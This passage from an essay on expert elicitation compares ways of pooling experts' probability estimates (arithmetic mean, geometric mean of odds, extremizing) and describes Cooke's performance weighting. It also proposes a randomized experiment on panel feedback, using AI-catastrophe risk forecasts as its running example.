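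Someone then has to summarise the reasons. A facilitator may favour the arguments she agrees with if she knows the subject, or misunderstand them if she doesn't. A language model is quicker, and the mediator that Lorenz and Fritz built for their simulated panels uses a helpful format. It lists the arguments for higher and lower figures and the points of agreement and disagreement, without attributing any view to a particular expert. Whoever writes the summary, the people whose reasons went into it should approve the wording before it goes out. They will notice if the assumption behind a number has disappeared, as happened to the simulated expert who abandoned a reasonable estimate of ransoms. The summary should link to the original reasons.

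Bolger and colleagues note that the laboratory evidence also doesn't settle how many rounds to run or whether to reveal members' status and confidence. Confidence is a poor guide to which expert is right, so there is little reason to attach a confidence rating to each argument. There is more reason to include bounds on each estimate, because they show readers how firmly a colleague holds it.

### The average can matter more than the exchange

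Suppose that two experts finish the last round at 0.1% and 20%. The mean of their probabilities is about 10%. The organiser could instead take the geometric mean of their odds:

pooled odds = (first odds × second odds × … × last odds)^(1 ÷ number of experts)

The two experts' odds are about 0.001 and 0.25. The square root of their product is 0.0158, which is a probability of about 1.6%. Taking the mean of the two probabilities instead gives about 10%, more than six times as high, from the same two estimates. The median doesn't help, because with two experts it is the same as the mean.

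The table shows the result of combining the skeptics' median with the concerned participants' median in a real case, the 2023 debate on AI risk, before and after eight weeks of argument. The last row is for the panel of 12 with one member at 0.1%, ten at 1% and one at 40%.

| Estimates | Mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Before the debate: 0.10% and 25% | 12.6% | 1.8% |
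| After the debate: 0.12% and 20% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| Panel of 12 | 4.2% | 1.2% |

The debate changed the mean by 2.5 percentage points and the geometric mean by about 0.1. Switching between the two averages changes the result by more than eight points, so someone who wanted a high or low headline figure could get it more easily by choosing the average than through months of persuasion.

The mean and the geometric mean are sensitive to different outliers. The mean depends mostly on the highest estimates, so the member at 40% accounts for four fifths of the mean for the panel of 12. The geometric mean, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* puts it, takes experts seriously when they assign low probabilities. If nine experts say 5% and a tenth says one in a million, the geometric mean is 1.7%, and a single answer of zero makes it zero. Organisers who use it should ask any expert who answers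 0% to give the smallest probability they could defend.

The right pooling rule depends on why the experts differ. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) shows that the geometric mean of odds is exact in some cases, for instance when both reports repeat the same evidence or when two samples of equal size are averaged. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) cites studies in which this rule performed very well on real forecasts. But those forecasts had outcomes within a few years, and they can't show how the rule performs on estimates between 0.1% and 20% for an event that has never happened.

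*Average probabilities, not log odds* makes the opposing case with the example of someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and has no idea whom to trust. The mean is 5.5% and the geometric rule gives 3.2%. Suppose a sealed box is equally likely to contain a machine that fails 0.1% of the time or one that fails 20% of the time. The chance of failure is 10.05%, and anyone who bet at odds based on the geometric rule's 1.6% would lose money on average. The mean is right if one expert has the correct model of the world and the other is wrong.

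The disagreement about AI looks partly like the sealed box, because the camps hold conflicting views of how advanced AI would behave. It also comes partly from people reading the same evidence with different amounts of optimism. Neither averaging rule fits both kinds of disagreement, so the organiser should choose a headline average before she sees any estimates, publish the other average beside it, and release every individual estimate without names.

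She should be especially careful with extremizing, which multiplies the average log-odds by a number larger than one. *Every pooling rule has its world* cites two studies in which this improved scores in forecasting tournaments. It makes sense when experts hold separate evidence, because their average is then too close to 50%, as it was for the three experts with separate tests. But extremizing pushes every estimate away from 50%, and a factor of 1.5 would turn 1.6% into 0.2%. A factor tuned on elections and border disputes could make an AI catastrophe look eight times less likely even though nobody had learnt anything about AI.

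### The case for no exchange

The evidence that exchange improves a panel's average is weak, so an organiser might skip it and spend the money on more experts or on finding out which ones are good. Roger Cooke, who found that agreement among experts doesn't predict a panel's performance, developed the best-known method for identifying good experts. In his classical model, experts answer the questions of interest and a set of test questions whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each question, they give a median and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. The organiser then weights the experts by their performance on the test questions.

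Each expert's weight has two parts. One is a calibration score, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. The other rewards narrow ranges, so an expert can't score well by being vague. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight.

Suppose there are ten test questions. One true value falls below Alice's range, one falls above it, and the other eight are split evenly above and below her medians. Her calibration score is about 0.83. Three true values fall below Bob's range, two fall above it, and the remaining five are split three and two around his medians. His score is about 0.014. If their ranges are equally narrow, Alice's answer to the real question gets about 60 times as much weight as Bob's.

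This avoids most of the problems with discussion. Persuasive people gain no extra influence, nobody has to weigh a colleague's reputation, and the experts' errors stay as independent as they were. It also relies on measured skill instead of poor signals of skill, such as seniority and confidence.

The method depends on test questions that resemble the real ones, so it is hard to apply to catastrophes. McCaslin and colleagues point out that most studies of forecasting cover periods of up to two years. They cite Philip Tetlock and colleagues, who found that experts forecasting 25 years ahead still beat simple extrapolation on some types of question, but were much less accurate than when forecasting two years ahead. Nobody knows how quickly accuracy declines after 25 years. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, weighting by short-run accuracy would have done little to decide between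 the camps.

A score based on ten questions is also noisy. If one more true value had fallen below Alice's range, her score would have dropped from 0.83 to about 0.31. Perfectly calibrated experts miss three or more of ten questions about 7% of the time, so the weights partly reflect luck.

Weighting the experts' estimates also cannot correct for a misunderstood question. An excellent forecaster who takes "AI kills a million people" to include traffic accidents in self-driving cars will give a wrong answer that receives a high weight, and only checking how the forecaster understood the question will reveal the error. This is the best argument for some contact between the experts and the organiser, even if the experts never see each other's estimates.

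An elicitation can use both weighting and exchange, and Bolger and colleagues mention Delphi studies that weight members by measured performance. An organiser can put test questions in the first round and apply the resulting weights to the estimates from either round. For milestones, the weighted average is worth reporting alongside the equally weighted one, because suitable test questions exist. For catastrophes, it is better used to check how much the result depends on which experts one trusts.

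### An experiment inside the elicitation

Any large elicitation could also test whether exchanging reasons or numbers improves experts' judgments. For example, an organiser could divide 200 experts into 20 panels of ten, collect private first estimates, and then randomly assign five panels to each kind of feedback.

| | No numbers | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| **No reasons** | Members think again and re-estimate | Members see the median and the spread |
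| **Reasons** | Members see reasons with the estimates removed | Members see both |

For the comparison to mean anything, an editor has to remove the figures from the reasons shown to panels that see reasons alone, because experts often include their estimates ("I said 5% because…"). The panels without feedback need the same amount of time as the others. If the first estimates fall into two camps, the organizer should spread both across all panels. Separating the camps may have hardened views in the persuasion tournament. After the second estimates, every panel can see all the reasons and estimates and answer a third time, so no expert misses the exchange and the client still gets its result.

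The questionnaire should include 20 or 30 questions that will resolve within a year or two, alongside the questions about catastrophe. The catastrophe questions will show which feedback changed people's estimates, but only the resolvable ones can show which feedback made people more accurate. If exchanging numbers brings the extinction estimates closer together but doesn't improve accuracy on the resolvable questions, the organiser has good reason to distrust the convergence.

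The organiser must treat the panel as the unit of analysis, because ten people who read the same comments make similar mistakes afterwards. The usual correction is

effective number = number of experts ÷ [1 + (panel size − 1) × correlation within panels].

If the correlation within panels is 0.1, then 200 experts in panels of ten count as 200 ÷ 1.9, or about 105 independent ones. This slightly understates the number, because members of the panels without feedback don't influence each other. A researcher who treated all 200 as independent would find "significant" effects about 15% of the time when there were none, instead of the intended 5%.

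Smaller panels give a larger effective sample. In panels of five, 200 experts are equivalent to about 143 independent experts, compared with only 69 in panels of 20. Small panels also give the organiser more separate conversations to average, and discussion helped most in the Buenos Aires experiment when conversations were averaged this way. However, each small panel has less knowledge to share.

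Even this experiment could detect only fairly large effects. Comparing the ten panels that saw reasons with the ten that did not gives a margin of error of about ±0.4 standard deviations of an individual's error. Estimating what reasons add when people already see numbers means comparing five panels with five, which gives a margin of about ±0.6. Adjusting for the accuracy of each panel's first estimates would narrow these margins. If panels' errors before and after the exchange have a correlation of 0.8, the margins shrink by 40%, to roughly ±0.25 and ±0.35.

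An effect of 0.1 would still be too small to detect. But the design costs little more to run than an ordinary elicitation, since the experts do much the same work. Organisers who used the same four conditions could also pool their results, and pooling four such studies would halve the margins of error.
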